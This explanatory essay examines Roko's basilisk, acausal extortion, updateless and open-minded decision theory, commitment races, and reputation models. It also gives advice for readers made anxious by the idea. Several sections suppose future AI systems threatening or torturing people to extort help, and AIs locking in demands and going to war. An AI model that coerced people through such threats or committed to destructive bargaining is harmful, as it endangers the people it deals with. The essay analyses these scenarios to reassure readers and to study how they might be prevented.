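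The worried reader thought they did know. The reader argued that an AI is more likely to want to exist than to resent its creators. Roko's version is also by far the best known, the reader said, so agents trying to coordinate without contact might settle on it because it stands out. The other participants answered that fame on an internet forum has almost no influence on which AI somebody eventually builds. They added that making one AI more likely makes others less likely, and that those others would want to exist just as much.

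The reader then suggested that all the possible AIs might act as a group, since all of them would be human-made AIs. One participant doubted this, because AIs that don't care about people may have nothing else in common, and some possible AIs would care about people. The reader next argued that an AI might regard a slightly different version of itself as the same being, much as a person who loses a brain cell remains the same person. The participant replied that an AI with that attitude has no reason to threaten somebody whose help could change it only slightly.

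According to this last reply, the believer's donation either affects which AI comes to exist, in which case it helps one and harms another, or gives no AI a reason to care about it. The reply is weaker against acts that would bring forward AI of every kind, because no rival AI seems to lose from them. Even so, hurrying would probably favour the AIs of careless developers over those of careful ones, and all of these AIs would still rather bluff.

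*Roko's basilisk* also argues that the AI making the threat would face a similar one. The AI couldn't be sure that it wasn't in a simulation, run by something more powerful to see whether it would torture people. This scenario is no better supported than the original, but anyone who takes the original seriously should give it similar weight.

Obedience also invites more demands. If distant agents can respond to a person's habits, and she gives in whenever she imagines a threat, then every agent she might imagine has a reason to threaten her. The participant who raised this concluded that the safest course was not to act on any such threat. The point applies more obviously to people, since a donor who tells others that she gave out of fear is in more danger from someone who wants her money now than from a machine that doesn't exist. In the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 194 respondents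 thought that arguments like the basilisk were dangerous for social reasons, such as a cult using them, 63 for purely decision-theoretic reasons, and 136 for both.

### Norms among distant agents

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about how such agents could reach agreement, thinks the usual picture is mistaken. It shows one agent bargaining with one human, each endlessly simulating the other, including the other's simulation of itself. Critch argues that agents would do better to write short arguments or proofs about what both would accept, which can be finished. They would also do better to work out what many distant agents would approve of than to strike a deal with one of them. The result would look more like a society with general norms than a series of private bargains.

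He expects those norms to include respect for boundaries, which means getting the consent of whatever is on the other side of a skin, fence or border before dealing with it. For example, he says aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. Extortion by torture would be a serious breach. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that sane agents should oppose anyone who threatens to bring about whatever their target most dislikes, because nobody wants to live in a world where that is a normal way to negotiate.

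This gives frightened readers less protection than the argument about bluffing, which doesn't depend on the agent having any scruples. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms. The worried reader wondered whether powerful agents might respect one another's boundaries and ignore those of humans, much as people kill microbes with soap. A commenter on Critch's essay argued that the more powerful an agent is, the less it needs anyone's cooperation.

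### Why the reassurance stops at humans

Wei Dai agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work. But he is "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values, because the reasons not to worry will then no longer apply.

A human can't tell a punisher from a bluffer, but one AI might be able to read another's code, as Alice can read Bob's in the LessWrong wiki's example. The difference between *p* and *b* in the inequality could then be as large as 1, which would give agents a reason to become real punishers. In a 2014 comment, Yudkowsky allows that two AIs with strong enough knowledge of each other might trust one another to follow through. The target's code can also leak, which would expose the target to the retro blackmail that Soares and Fallenstein describe.

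An AI in that position would need a policy of refusal that worked, and theorists haven't finished designing one. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally shown that theories such as updateless decision theory give in to blackmail, or formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. Wei Dai thinks that a full understanding will require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from very capable AI, which is why he wants AI systems to be good at philosophy. He wasn't sure that any of this belonged in advice for anxious readers, and Raemon agreed that someone in distress was unlikely to find it useful to work on.

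### What someone who gave in should do

If the sceptics are right, a person who acted out of fear can stop. She doesn't have to be steadfast, as she would with a blackmailer who might test her. If she panics next month and sends another 50 dollars, she loses that money but is otherwise in the same position, and she can stop again the next day.

She can then judge what she did as she would judge any other act. A gift to a good research group is still a good gift, even if she made it for a poor reason. If she spent money her family needed, she owes them something. If she passed the argument on to a friend while frightened, and it frightened the friend too, she might apologise. She needn't demand her donation back to prove that she refuses threats, and some people will decide to keep giving.

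Some people will also find that they never gave in. In the 2016 survey, readers who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. But their most common donation was ten dollars, while the AI in the threat demands all of a person's disposable income. The survey's organiser suspected that people who can worry about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general, and donate for that reason.

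### The fear itself

Most respondents to the 2016 survey who had worried about the basilisk got over it quickly. Of the 1,518 who answered a question about the longest time they had spent worrying, 714 chose none, 711 chose an hour or less, and 93 chose a day or more, including 13 who chose a month or more. The survey answers aren't fully consistent, since far more people reported some worry than reported any anxiety. Respondents with an anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) were much more likely to have felt anxious.

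Better arguments may not help the few people who stay frightened. Raemon's impression is that they are often in an anxiety loop, where worrying about the problem and looking for one more explanation of it mainly lead to more worrying. One person who replied to his post had been thinking about the subject for about ten months. They had spent the previous few days reading page after page about it, including his post, and felt stuck. Their main worry was that they had already thought about it in too much detail.

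Clinicians see the same pattern in other fears. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, all of whom excessively sought reassurance from other people, books and the internet. Sixteen of the twenty did so every day. All ten with OCD and half of those with health anxiety said reassurance usually made them feel better, but the relief was brief in both groups. One woman felt relieved by her doctor's answer, then thought of another question as soon as she left the room. Six of those with OCD said they were looking for certainty.

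These patients feared things like illness, contamination and harming someone, so the comparison with a future AI is only an analogy. What clinicians call existential OCD, in which the obsessions concern philosophical questions, is a closer match. Sheppard Pratt, an American psychiatric hospital, distinguishes it from ordinary philosophical inquiry, which people can enjoy even when it is hard. People with existential OCD feel they need to find "the answer", and the search distresses them and interferes with their lives.

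The main treatment is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what frightens them without doing what they normally do to relieve the fear. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain that patients learn by staying uncertain long enough to discover that what they predicted doesn't happen, and that reassurance ends the uncertainty too early. Nobody can wait long enough to see whether a future AI punishes them, but a frightened reader could still learn that she can leave the question open and get on with her day.

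The International OCD Foundation's *To Be Or Not To Be, That Is The Obsession* partly conflicts with Yudkowsky and Raemon's advice to keep off the subject, which Raemon admits is hard to follow. The article warns that people who tell themselves not to think about something end up thinking about it more. It recommends letting the thoughts come, and even inviting them, until they become easier to tolerate. Both kinds of advice agree on the most important point here, which is to stop looking for an argument that will end all doubt. Reading Yudkowsky's reasons once could help someone who didn't know them, but rereading them every night is probably a form of compulsive checking.

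Chatbots may make this habit harder to break. Unlike a friend, who eventually gets tired of answering, a chatbot will answer the same question at any hour and can rephrase its reply until it fits the doubt exactly. Zaboski and colleagues suspect that this interferes with treatment, a hypothesis they describe as untested. IOCDF's *Digital reassurance seeking in OCD* (2026) similarly says that chatbots go on reassuring people when a skilled therapist would see that more reassurance was harmful. One of its suggestions is to go for a walk and leave the phone at home.

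Friends shouldn't just refuse to talk about the threat. People in the 2017 interviews became more afraid when others withheld reassurance, and some of those with OCD felt angry or abandoned. Halldorsson and Salkovskis distinguish reassurance, which is meant to make someone more certain they are safe, from support, which is meant to help them cope with feeling afraid. A friend can offer company and sympathy without going through the argument again. They may also need to address guilt, especially if the person is ashamed of having given in. In *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, Haciomeroglu (2020) studied 53 patients and 591 other people and found that those who sought reassurance more intensely also felt more guilt, although this doesn't show which causes which.

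Raemon offers his advice as first guesses. He starts with sleep, exercise (a ten-minute walk for anyone who finds exercise difficult), regular meals and time with friends, preferably in person because he thinks text is a poor way to calm somebody down. He also recommends therapy, and a therapist can treat the anxiety without knowing any decision theory. He says people with persistent, intrusive thoughts about the subject should ask a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety, and he guesses that one of these conditions plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last over a month.

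## Whether learning a new argument is a reason to change the plan

The frightened donor stopped paying because of a new argument, not because she learned that the threatener was bluffing or that nobody would ever build the machine. She could in principle have thought of the argument on the day she first paid. This is a difficulty for updateless decision theory, under which she should keep to the plan that looked best beforehand. That plan was to pay, because it had never occurred to her that threateners might choose targets by how those targets respond to threats. She could have planned for news she was able to imagine, such as the threatener's death, but not for an idea she didn't have.

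On the view that one policy covers a whole life, the argument is one more input to which the woman's policy assigns an act. That suits an outside observer who can list all the inputs, but she had to choose her plan without knowing them all. She could have allowed for "something I haven't thought of", which might have made her slower to commit herself, but she still wouldn't have known what to do when it turned out to be an argument for refusing.

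Awareness growth means thinking of a possibility or argument one had never considered, as opposed to learning which known possibility is true. The standard rule for learning from evidence doesn't cover it. Someone certain that either X or Y is true has left no probability for Z. If Z then occurs to her, she can't reach a sensible view of it by updating her old probabilities on evidence, and has to assign new ones.

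### Revising the prior one should have had

Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) what a committed agent should do when it learns a new argument. They are concerned with AI systems that bind themselves to a plan before they have thought of everything that matters.

A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and keeps to the plan. This makes it consistent, but it does badly if it overlooked something important when it made the plan. Sometimes the agent can't even follow the old plan, for example when it discovers a rule of the game that forbids its next move. A closed-minded person who had planned to pay would keep paying, however many good arguments for refusing she read.

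An open-minded agent will change its plan because of a new idea. It goes back to its prior, the probabilities it held before seeing any evidence, and replaces them with the ones it now thinks it should have started with if it had known of every possibility it knows of today. It then follows the plan that looks best by the new prior, choosing only among plans that match what it has already done. The agent is still updateless about events, so it doesn't count the evidence it has seen since, such as a threat against it.

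Because a plan must match the past, someone who has already paid can no longer choose "never pay," but she can still choose "pay at first, then refuse."

Macé and colleagues leave open how to choose the new prior. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities fixed and makes room for the new one. If the donor used to think serious threats were twice as common as bluffs, she should still think so after reading the counter-argument. But the counter-argument draws attention to how easily a bluffer can profit from people who pay, which is a reason to think bluffs are more common than she thought. Some philosophers reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule on similar grounds, because a new idea can bear on how likely the old possibilities were.

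### Alice and the crazy driver

Their worked example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but foresees how she will respond. She gets 0 if he swerves and she drives straight, −1 if she swerves and he doesn't, and −10 if they crash. He drives straight if he foresees that she would then swerve, and he swerves if he foresees that she would drive straight regardless. Alice's best plan is therefore to drive straight whatever he does.

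There may also be a "crazy" predictor who drives straight whatever Alice plans. He needn't be irrational, since he may have misread her. Someone committed to a standard of fairness she has never thought of poses a similar problem. If the prior chance of meeting the crazy predictor is *p*, planning always to drive straight is worth −10*p* to Alice. Planning to swerve when the other driver doesn't is worth −1, because the ordinary predictor will take advantage of it by driving straight. She should plan to swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

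Now suppose Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She plans to drive straight and expects the predictor to swerve. Instead he drives straight at her, and she realizes for the first time that such people might exist. A closed-minded Alice keeps going, while an open-minded Alice asks how likely she should have thought them at the outset. If she decides that the two types were equally likely (an assumption Macé and colleagues use for illustration and call unrealistic), driving straight is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she decides that the crazy type had a one-in-twenty chance, driving straight is worth −0.5, so she keeps going and may well crash.

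An ordinary predictor can exploit the Alice who would swerve. He foresees that driving at her will give her the idea, so he does it, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that prevents this by returning to the old plan whenever a revision would let someone exploit it. But Alice then drives straight at crazy predictors as well. No version can always be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior, and they prefer the one that is best by the revised prior, though it can be exploited. At even odds, the unexploitable version would have Alice give up 4 on average to avoid an occasional loss of 1, which doesn't seem worthwhile.

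### Applying the theory to someone who has paid

Alice starts out refusing threats, and a new idea makes her give in. The donor moved in the other direction, but the same method applies to her. Suppose the donor first thought that all threateners were stubborn, meaning that they make threats regardless of how people will respond and carry them out if people refuse. She would lose 10 by paying and 50 by refusing, so she plans to pay. Then she reads that some threateners forecast how people will respond and leave refusers alone. Let *s* be the share of stubborn threateners in the prior she should have had. A plan to refuse loses 50*s* on average and a plan to pay loses 10, so refusing is better if *s* is below 0.2.

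That comparison is for someone who has paid nothing yet. If she has already paid three of ten instalments, she can stop now or pay the rest. An accurate predictor would not have threatened someone who stops at three, so stopping loses 53 only against stubborn threateners, and it beats paying in full if *s* is below about 0.19. If she has already paid eight and predictors always inflict the full punishment, paying the last two is still better. Open-minded updatelessness therefore permits late refusal, and her earlier payments weaken the case for it only to the extent that they made her worth threatening.

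The theory is also demanding. Even when the arrival of a threat shows that the threatener is stubborn, she must refuse him and lose 50, because the plan was best by a prior that did not take the threat into account. Adding an open mind will not make this more attractive to anyone who sided with Schwarz in the one-dollar blackmail case.

The donor's awareness may also not have grown at all. She may have already known that bullies pick on people who give in, but failed to apply it to her own case. Then she learned of no new possibility and only reasoned further from what she knew. Macé and colleagues reasonably set aside this kind of learning, because there is no agreed method for working out what probability one should once have given to a matter of logic. Most changes of mind about threats probably involve both further reasoning and new awareness, and the theory gives clear advice only about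 new awareness.

### How long an old prior deserves respect

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), by the decision theorist Abram Demski, defends open-minded updateless decision theory (UDT). Its main example builds on a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, an updateless person pays, because before the toss the plan of paying was worth $4,950 on average.

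In Demski's version, Omega returns a week later and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. It will ask again every week forever, just as it would have brought $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. The calculation is the same each time, so an updateless person never stops paying. By the hundredth week, they have given away $10,000 for the sake of a world they know does not exist. Demski expects many readers who would happily pay once to feel foolish by then. He thinks they will feel even more foolish if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because the other outcome was never possible.

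Demski traces the problem to the prior. An agent that can learn about many kinds of world has to start by taking many of them seriously, including silly ones. He imagines a prior that gives even odds to "Lizard World", whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on current information. An updateless agent with this prior will turn Omega down on Earth because that policy is rewarded in Lizard World, even though the agent will never meet its inhabitants. A person who sends money to an imagined machine is in much the same position, and a theory that forbids her to revise her prior gives her no way to correct the mistake.

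Defenders of strict updatelessness can reply that the agent passes up the act that is best in its current situation only when its prior supplies a good reason. Demski answers that a reason found in one's prior need not be a good one. Suppose we were building an AI and had narrowed the prior that humans actually endorse to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. We would want the AI to find out which was right and drop the other, rather than hedge between them forever. Demski thinks people are in this position with their own priors, which they are still working out.

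This supports the donor's change of mind more than it supports her sticking to it. Demski considers, but doesn't fully endorse, a condition he calls eventual learning, which lets an agent act on an old prior for a while but requires it to take account of any given fact eventually. An agent that met this condition would at some point stop paying Omega, and a refuser who met it would at some point start paying a stubborn blackmailer who hurt her every month.

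*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a more precise guide to when new information should count. In its version of the problem, Omega asks for $10, offers $100, and uses a biased coin, after first showing the player some practice tosses. If Omega bases its reward on what the player would have done after seeing those same tosses, the player should use them, and pay as long as the chance of being asked to pay looks lower than 10/11. If Omega bases it on what the player would do across every possible set of practice tosses, the player should ignore the tosses and pay regardless. In general, the player should use a piece of information exactly when the predictor takes it as given.

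If a threatener decides whether to threaten a woman by asking what she would do after reading the counter-argument, she has every reason to act on it. If the threatener knows only that she has a one in five chance of reading it, the threatener is closer to the second Omega, and what she does after reading it has to make sense as part of a plan that also covers the case where she doesn't read it. Few targets know which kind of threatener they face.

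### Whether an agent can learn and stay committed

Critics doubt that open-minded updatelessness removes the basic difficulty. Learning helps an agent act well, but an agent that responds to what it learns gives others a way to influence it. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can influence the decision too, and if it doesn't, the agent has merely fixed its plan in advance. These critics think Macé and colleagues have described a promising kind of partial commitment, but say that whether it benefits the agent still depends on guesses about the other agents.

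A blunter objection is that a commitment loses its force if the person who made it can revoke it. In the game of chicken, a driver throws her steering wheel out of the window so that she can no longer swerve. If Alice is known to be open to new ideas, the other driver has an incentive to supply one that would change her plan. Supporters reply that she loses nothing when judged by her own revised prior, because she does what she would have planned to do had she been fully informed. They add that others can exploit her only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know.

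The reply is fair if Alice gives each new idea the weight it deserves, but people under threat often don't. A threatener who can't change the true share of stubborn threateners may be able to make it feel much larger, often just by describing one terrible case.

### When the next argument favours paying

If a new argument may persuade someone to stop paying, another may persuade her to start again. The donor has already changed her mind twice, since Roko's argument was also new to her when it persuaded her to pay. Someone who simply acts on the latest argument has no policy of refusal, and a threatener can get her to pay by making sure to argue last.

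Open-minded updatelessness is better than this, because the person judges the plan by everything she now knows. In the example with stubborn threateners and predictors, the test was whether *s* is below 0.2. Two women who hear about the two groups in opposite orders should apply the same test, and if both settle on 0.1 for *s*, both refuse. The order of the arguments doesn't matter, except for any payments made along the way. Repeating an argument that someone has already weighed shouldn't change her decision.

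So a genuine reversal needs a new consideration that shifts *s* or changes the stakes. Some such considerations will be sound, but the source of an argument helps only a little in identifying them. A blackmailer who explains that he has bound himself to carry out his threat gains 10 if she believes him. Stubborn and flexible blackmailers would both say this, so she learns almost nothing from it about which kind he is. The writers who tell her to ignore the basilisk collect nothing when she stops giving. But interested parties argue for refusal too. A government that urges families not to pay kidnappers wants fewer kidnappings next year, and the family, not the government, risks losing a child. An argument can also be correct whoever makes it. She should discount the argument's timing and vividness, then ask whether it would have moved her if she had read it in a library a year ago.

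Another possible test is whether she would have endorsed the revision in advance. This is hard to apply because her earlier self had no opinion on it, so she has to imagine one and decide how much of her present knowledge to include. If her earlier self knows that a serious threat has arrived, the advice is to pay 10 and avoid losing 50. If her earlier self doesn't know how threateners choose their targets, the advice is again to pay, since threats then seem to arrive whatever her policy is. Her earlier self advises refusing only if she understands how threateners choose and doesn't yet know whether one has chosen her. That is a sensible point of view for making policy, and open-minded updatelessness prescribes it, but a critic could fairly say that the advice depends mostly on what she decides her earlier self knows.

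The two reversals differ most clearly in how they affect the profit from making threats. Fewer threateners will find a payer worth threatening if they can foresee that she will start refusing. But if they can foresee that some argument would persuade a refuser to pay again, they will use it. This limits how open she can be to arguments for paying. Let *a* be the chance that a threatener's best argument would persuade her to pay. He will treat *a* as her chance of yielding, so she has to keep it below his break-even rate to deter him. A chance of one in four is low enough to deter a threatener who follows through, but a bluffer will still threaten her.

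This difference doesn't matter against stubborn threateners, who don't consider the profit from each target separately. It breaks the symmetry only to the extent that most threateners do consider it separately, meaning that *s* is low.

A cautious refuser could therefore treat the two kinds of revision differently. She could act on an argument for refusing as soon as it convinces her and she has checked what she would lose by stopping late, but apply an argument for paying only to threats that arrive after she has had time to think. A threatener then gains nothing by arguing with her during a threat. Occasionally, though, the argument for paying will be right, and she will suffer a harm of 50 that she could have avoided by paying 10.

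She would be unwise to go further and stop considering new arguments altogether so soon after discovering a large hole in her previous plan, because there may be others. Macé and colleagues list reasons an agent could have for closing its mind: staying open may take too much computation, may lead it to beliefs it now rejects, or may make its policy harder for others to predict. The last two do apply to someone who expects manipulation.

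### Racing to commit

Refusing to reconsider a plan is most valuable to the agent that commits first. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes agents that care only about the consequences of their acts. They are bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. Being first depends on what each agent knows, not on clock time. An agent loses the race if it learns of another's commitment while it is still free to respond.

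Agents in the race gain by committing before they have thought properly. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve, in self-defence, to punish bullies, and define bullying as asking for more than a fair share. One calculates fair shares with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and one can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 33 to the one with limited use and 67 to the other. If each adopts the rule that favours it, they demand about 117 units in total, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war.

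Kokotajlo adds that when he first learned about updatelessness he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he had no way to bind himself. Someone who has given in to a threat and has just read her first article on the subject might consider his experience before making a binding commitment to refuse. If she gave in recently, she is also likely to see threats where there are none, and can easily end up refusing hard but ordinary bargains.

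The race becomes especially strange when each side makes commitments about the other's commitments. She commits to refusing all threats. He commits to ignoring such commitments and punishing her anyway. She could then commit to ignoring his commitment, and so on. The results on the standard numbers are as follows.

| | He backs down from known refusers | He has locked himself in |
|---|---|---|
| She has locked herself in to refusing | Her 0, him 0 | Her −50, him −6 |
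| She pays anyone who won't back down | Depends on who expects the other to give way | Her −10, him +9 |

This has the structure of Chicken, and since the two commitments have the same form, logic alone doesn't favour the refuser. It doesn't help for both to wait and see, because if each one's rule is to work out what the other will do and then respond, neither calculation ever finishes. RationalWiki's advice to treat a threat against the policy as one more negative incentive describes what a consistent refuser does in the top row, but she can't use it to work out which column she is in.

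The target and the threatener can end up with the worst outcome even if neither reasons badly. It is worthwhile for the target to lock herself in if she thinks fewer than 20% of threateners have locked themselves in, and for the threatener to do so if he thinks fewer than 60% of targets have. If she guesses 10% and he guesses 30%, both lock themselves in, and each learns about the other's commitment too late to back out.

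### Why the two sides might refuse to look

Agents could avoid such collisions by checking what the other side has done. *Taboo "equilibrium"* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why they might choose not to, even if they could make perfectly credible commitments and read each other's programs. Suppose Bob can inspect Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. If he does, he can avoid making a demand that clashes with hers. But Alice can foresee that someone who looks first probably means to adapt, so she has a reason to add a clause that demands more if Bob looked. Bob must then either look and get a worse deal or commit blindly and risk a fight.

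He could instead commit blindly to a program that lowers its demands whenever they turn out to clash with Alice's, but she can write a clause for that too. The equivalent for the target of a threat is to refuse unless the threatener turns out to have bound himself to carry it out. This policy, though it sounds moderate, gives threateners a reason to bind themselves.

DiGiovanni doubts that the two sides can rely on reasoning alike. Two agents may share a decision theory and still differ in what evidence they have, how they model the situation and which shortcuts they take. Standard game theory often assumes that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each has chosen the best reply to what the other does. DiGiovanni thinks this is the wrong place to start when each side has a reason to stay ignorant of the other's plan. He would ask what each side is likely to believe and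 what it expects each choice to lead to. By that standard, "I won't let anyone exploit me" is a rule of thumb that still needs a reason. The standard is useful for someone who has just given in and is angry about it, because the wish never to be exploited again can lead her to refuse even when refusing wouldn't help.

Some researchers have concluded that it may be easier to make the collisions less destructive than to prevent them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that they all end up better off, whatever strategies they started with. In the numerical example, the two sides might agree that wherever bargaining would have ended with her losing 50 and him losing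 5, she will lose 20 and he will lose 2 instead, while each still bargains as if the larger amounts were at stake.

The last condition is the difficult one, since a threatener might make more threats once failure is less bad for him. DiGiovanni describes a kind of program that guards against this. It offers the milder outcome only to a counterpart that would have made the same demands without the offer, so anyone who raises their demands because of it loses the benefit. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a result that sufficiently transparent agents each have a reason to avoid the worst failures in this way. However, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, show that for some kinds of commitment, even deciding whether a suitable arrangement exists is computationally hard. A blackmailer and his victim also can't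 read each other's source code, so she has little way of knowing whether he would have asked for the same amount without the offer.

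## What a past payment tells the next threatener

Most threateners can't see how their target makes decisions, so they have to judge her by her record. If a woman paid a blackmailer last year and word got round, the next blackmailer will think she is more likely to pay him too. How much more likely depends on what he thinks the payment revealed about her and whether he thinks people like her change.

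Economists have worked on this since the 1970s, mostly by studying firms that want to scare off competitors. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines a player's reputation as what others believe about characteristics of hers that they can't observe but use to predict her behaviour. A type is one possible set of such characteristics. A target might be a payer, who gives in when refusing would leave her worse off, or a committed refuser, who never gives in. The threatener's estimate *p* in the earlier example comes from his beliefs about her type, so a payment he never hears about doesn't change it.

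### The chain-store paradox

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Sharing is better for the chain in that town, but a price war might deter rivals in later towns. A target faces the same choice with a series of threateners. Paying corresponds to sharing the market, and refusing and suffering the harm corresponds to starting a price war.

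Selten reasoned backward from the last town, where the chain has nobody left to frighten. It will share the market there, and the rival knows this and opens a shop. In town 19, a price war can't change what will happen in town 20, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning works back to the first town, so all 20 rivals open shops, although common sense suggests fighting the first few. On the standard numbers, a woman who knew she would meet exactly 20 threateners would pay every one of them and lose 200.

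Milgrom and Roberts point out that even if the chain started price wars in the first ten towns, the eleventh rival would still expect it to share the market. He is certain about its payoffs and how it reasons, so the earlier fighting would not change his mind. Under the same certainty, a past payment would not count against the person who made it, because everybody already knew that she would pay.

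The argument depends on there being a last town. Milgrom and Roberts show that without one, there is an equilibrium in which the chain would fight any rival that entered and rivals always stay away, but there is also one in which the chain always shares, and there are infinitely many in between, too many to predict what will happen.

### How a small doubt deters threats, and one payment removes it

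*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps the last town but drops the assumption that rivals are certain what the chain prefers. They think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share. The chain knows whether it is strong, but the rivals can only judge by what it does.

A weak chain now has a reason to fight early, since fighting makes it look strong. Rivals foresee this, so they stay away even though they are nearly sure the chain is weak. In one case, a rival that enters would break even on average if the chain were equally likely to fight or share. There, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain. A weak chain starts to give in some of the time only near the end, and rivals then start to test it.

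Even a small suspicion that the target is committed to refusing can grow quickly, because serious threateners are cautious. On the standard numbers, a serious threatener makes a threat only if he thinks the chance of refusal is below 0.6. A committed refuser would certainly refuse, so by Bayes' rule each refusal raises the probability that the target is committed by a factor of at least 1/0.6. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, it passes 0.6 after at most 13 refusals, and no serious threatener will threaten her after that.

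The heavy loss from thirteen refusals at 50 each is an upper limit. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the early threateners mostly don't try, because they expect her to refuse whatever her type. Milgrom and Roberts calculate a similar limit for a chain that always fights. If every rival can earn at least three-quarters as much by staying out as by entering unopposed, rivals will test the chain at most four times when the initial doubt is one in a thousand, and at most 14 times when it is one in a billion.

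A committed refuser never pays, so one payment shows that a woman isn't committed. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the probability that she is committed then falls to zero and stays there, even if she later refuses somebody. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a firm that once fails to fight never fights again, and that rivals enter every remaining market. If the woman with 20 threateners pays the fifth, she also pays the remaining 15.

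This is the best support in economics for the idea that after yielding once, it is too late to refuse, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that committed refusers never pay. Suppose instead that they pay 10% of the time, that payers pay 70% of the time, and that the threatener thinks the woman is equally likely to be either. He then expects her to pay with a probability of 40%. If he learns that she has paid somebody, that probability rises to about 63%, but a run of refusals could lower it again. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they chose a model in which a reputation is easily destroyed, and add that "The power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility."

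The loss is permanent because types are assumed never to change. In Kreps and Wilson's model, chance sets the chain's payoffs once, before the first town, and they stay the same to the end. A payment proves what the woman was like on the day she paid, but not what she is like five years later unless people stay the same.

The damage from a past payment also depends on whether each threatener knows that the others have heard about it. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the point that deterrence can survive even if every rival knows the chain is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The chain then still has a reason to fight one rival to deter the others. A payment that three gangs have each heard about privately therefore does less damage than one they have all read about in a newspaper.

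### When types can change

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain that observers eventually see through a reputation when types are fixed, because anyone who keeps receiving evidence about a fixed fact will learn it. For a reputation to last or come back, observers must see only part of the evidence, reason about it imperfectly, or be trying to learn something that changes. For example, a regular customer who has one bad meal at a good restaurant may decide that something there has changed, rather than that all the earlier meals were lucky.

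*Reputation and Impermanent Types* (Wiseman, 2006) applies this to the chain store by letting the chain switch at random between tough and weak. Wiseman finds that the chain can sustain a reputation for toughness only if its type is persistent enough. If it is, and there are many markets, periods in which rivals enter alternate with periods in which they stay away. This is somewhat encouraging for someone who starts refusing after having paid, because in this model a concession does not invite threats for ever. But if threateners think people change their policy every few weeks, her refusals will not convince them that she will refuse the next threat.

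Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) reach a stronger result in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*. They suppose that a new player occasionally replaces the long-lived one, and that the people dealing with them can't see it happen. As the player becomes more patient and replacements become rarer, the least the player can earn in any equilibrium approaches the Stackelberg payoff, which is what someone could get by publicly committing to the best fixed course of action. This holds at the start and after any possible history, however discreditable, provided that there are enough possible types and replacements don't become rare too fast compared with the growth in patience.

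A patient enough woman who has just paid a threatener can still expect to do almost as well, averaged over a long future, as if she could publicly bind herself to refuse. Threateners can never be certain that she will pay again, because there is a small chance that someone committed to refusing has since taken her place, and her refusals can add to their doubt. She may still lose a lot in the first year, even if her long-run average is good.

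Rebuilding trust is also gradual. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a seller who can provide good or bad service. In any period, a newcomer may replace the seller without buyers noticing. Suppose this happens one time in ten, and half of the newcomers are committed to good service. Just after the seller cheats, buyers think there is a 5% chance that the seller is committed. Good service in the next three periods raises this to 14%, then 30%, then 59%. The chance that the seller will cheat next time stays the same throughout, so a long effort to win back trust does not guarantee that the effort will continue.

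Short memories can also help someone who has paid, because a payment older than the threateners' memory can't count against them. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which buyers see only what the seller did in the last *K* periods. An ordinary seller with a clean visible record cheats at once, then has to behave well for *K* periods in a row before the record is clean again. If *K* is long enough, a very patient seller still earns close to the Stackelberg payoff, whatever has happened before. But in this model every seller with a clean record is either committed or about to cheat, so a clean record proves little on its own.

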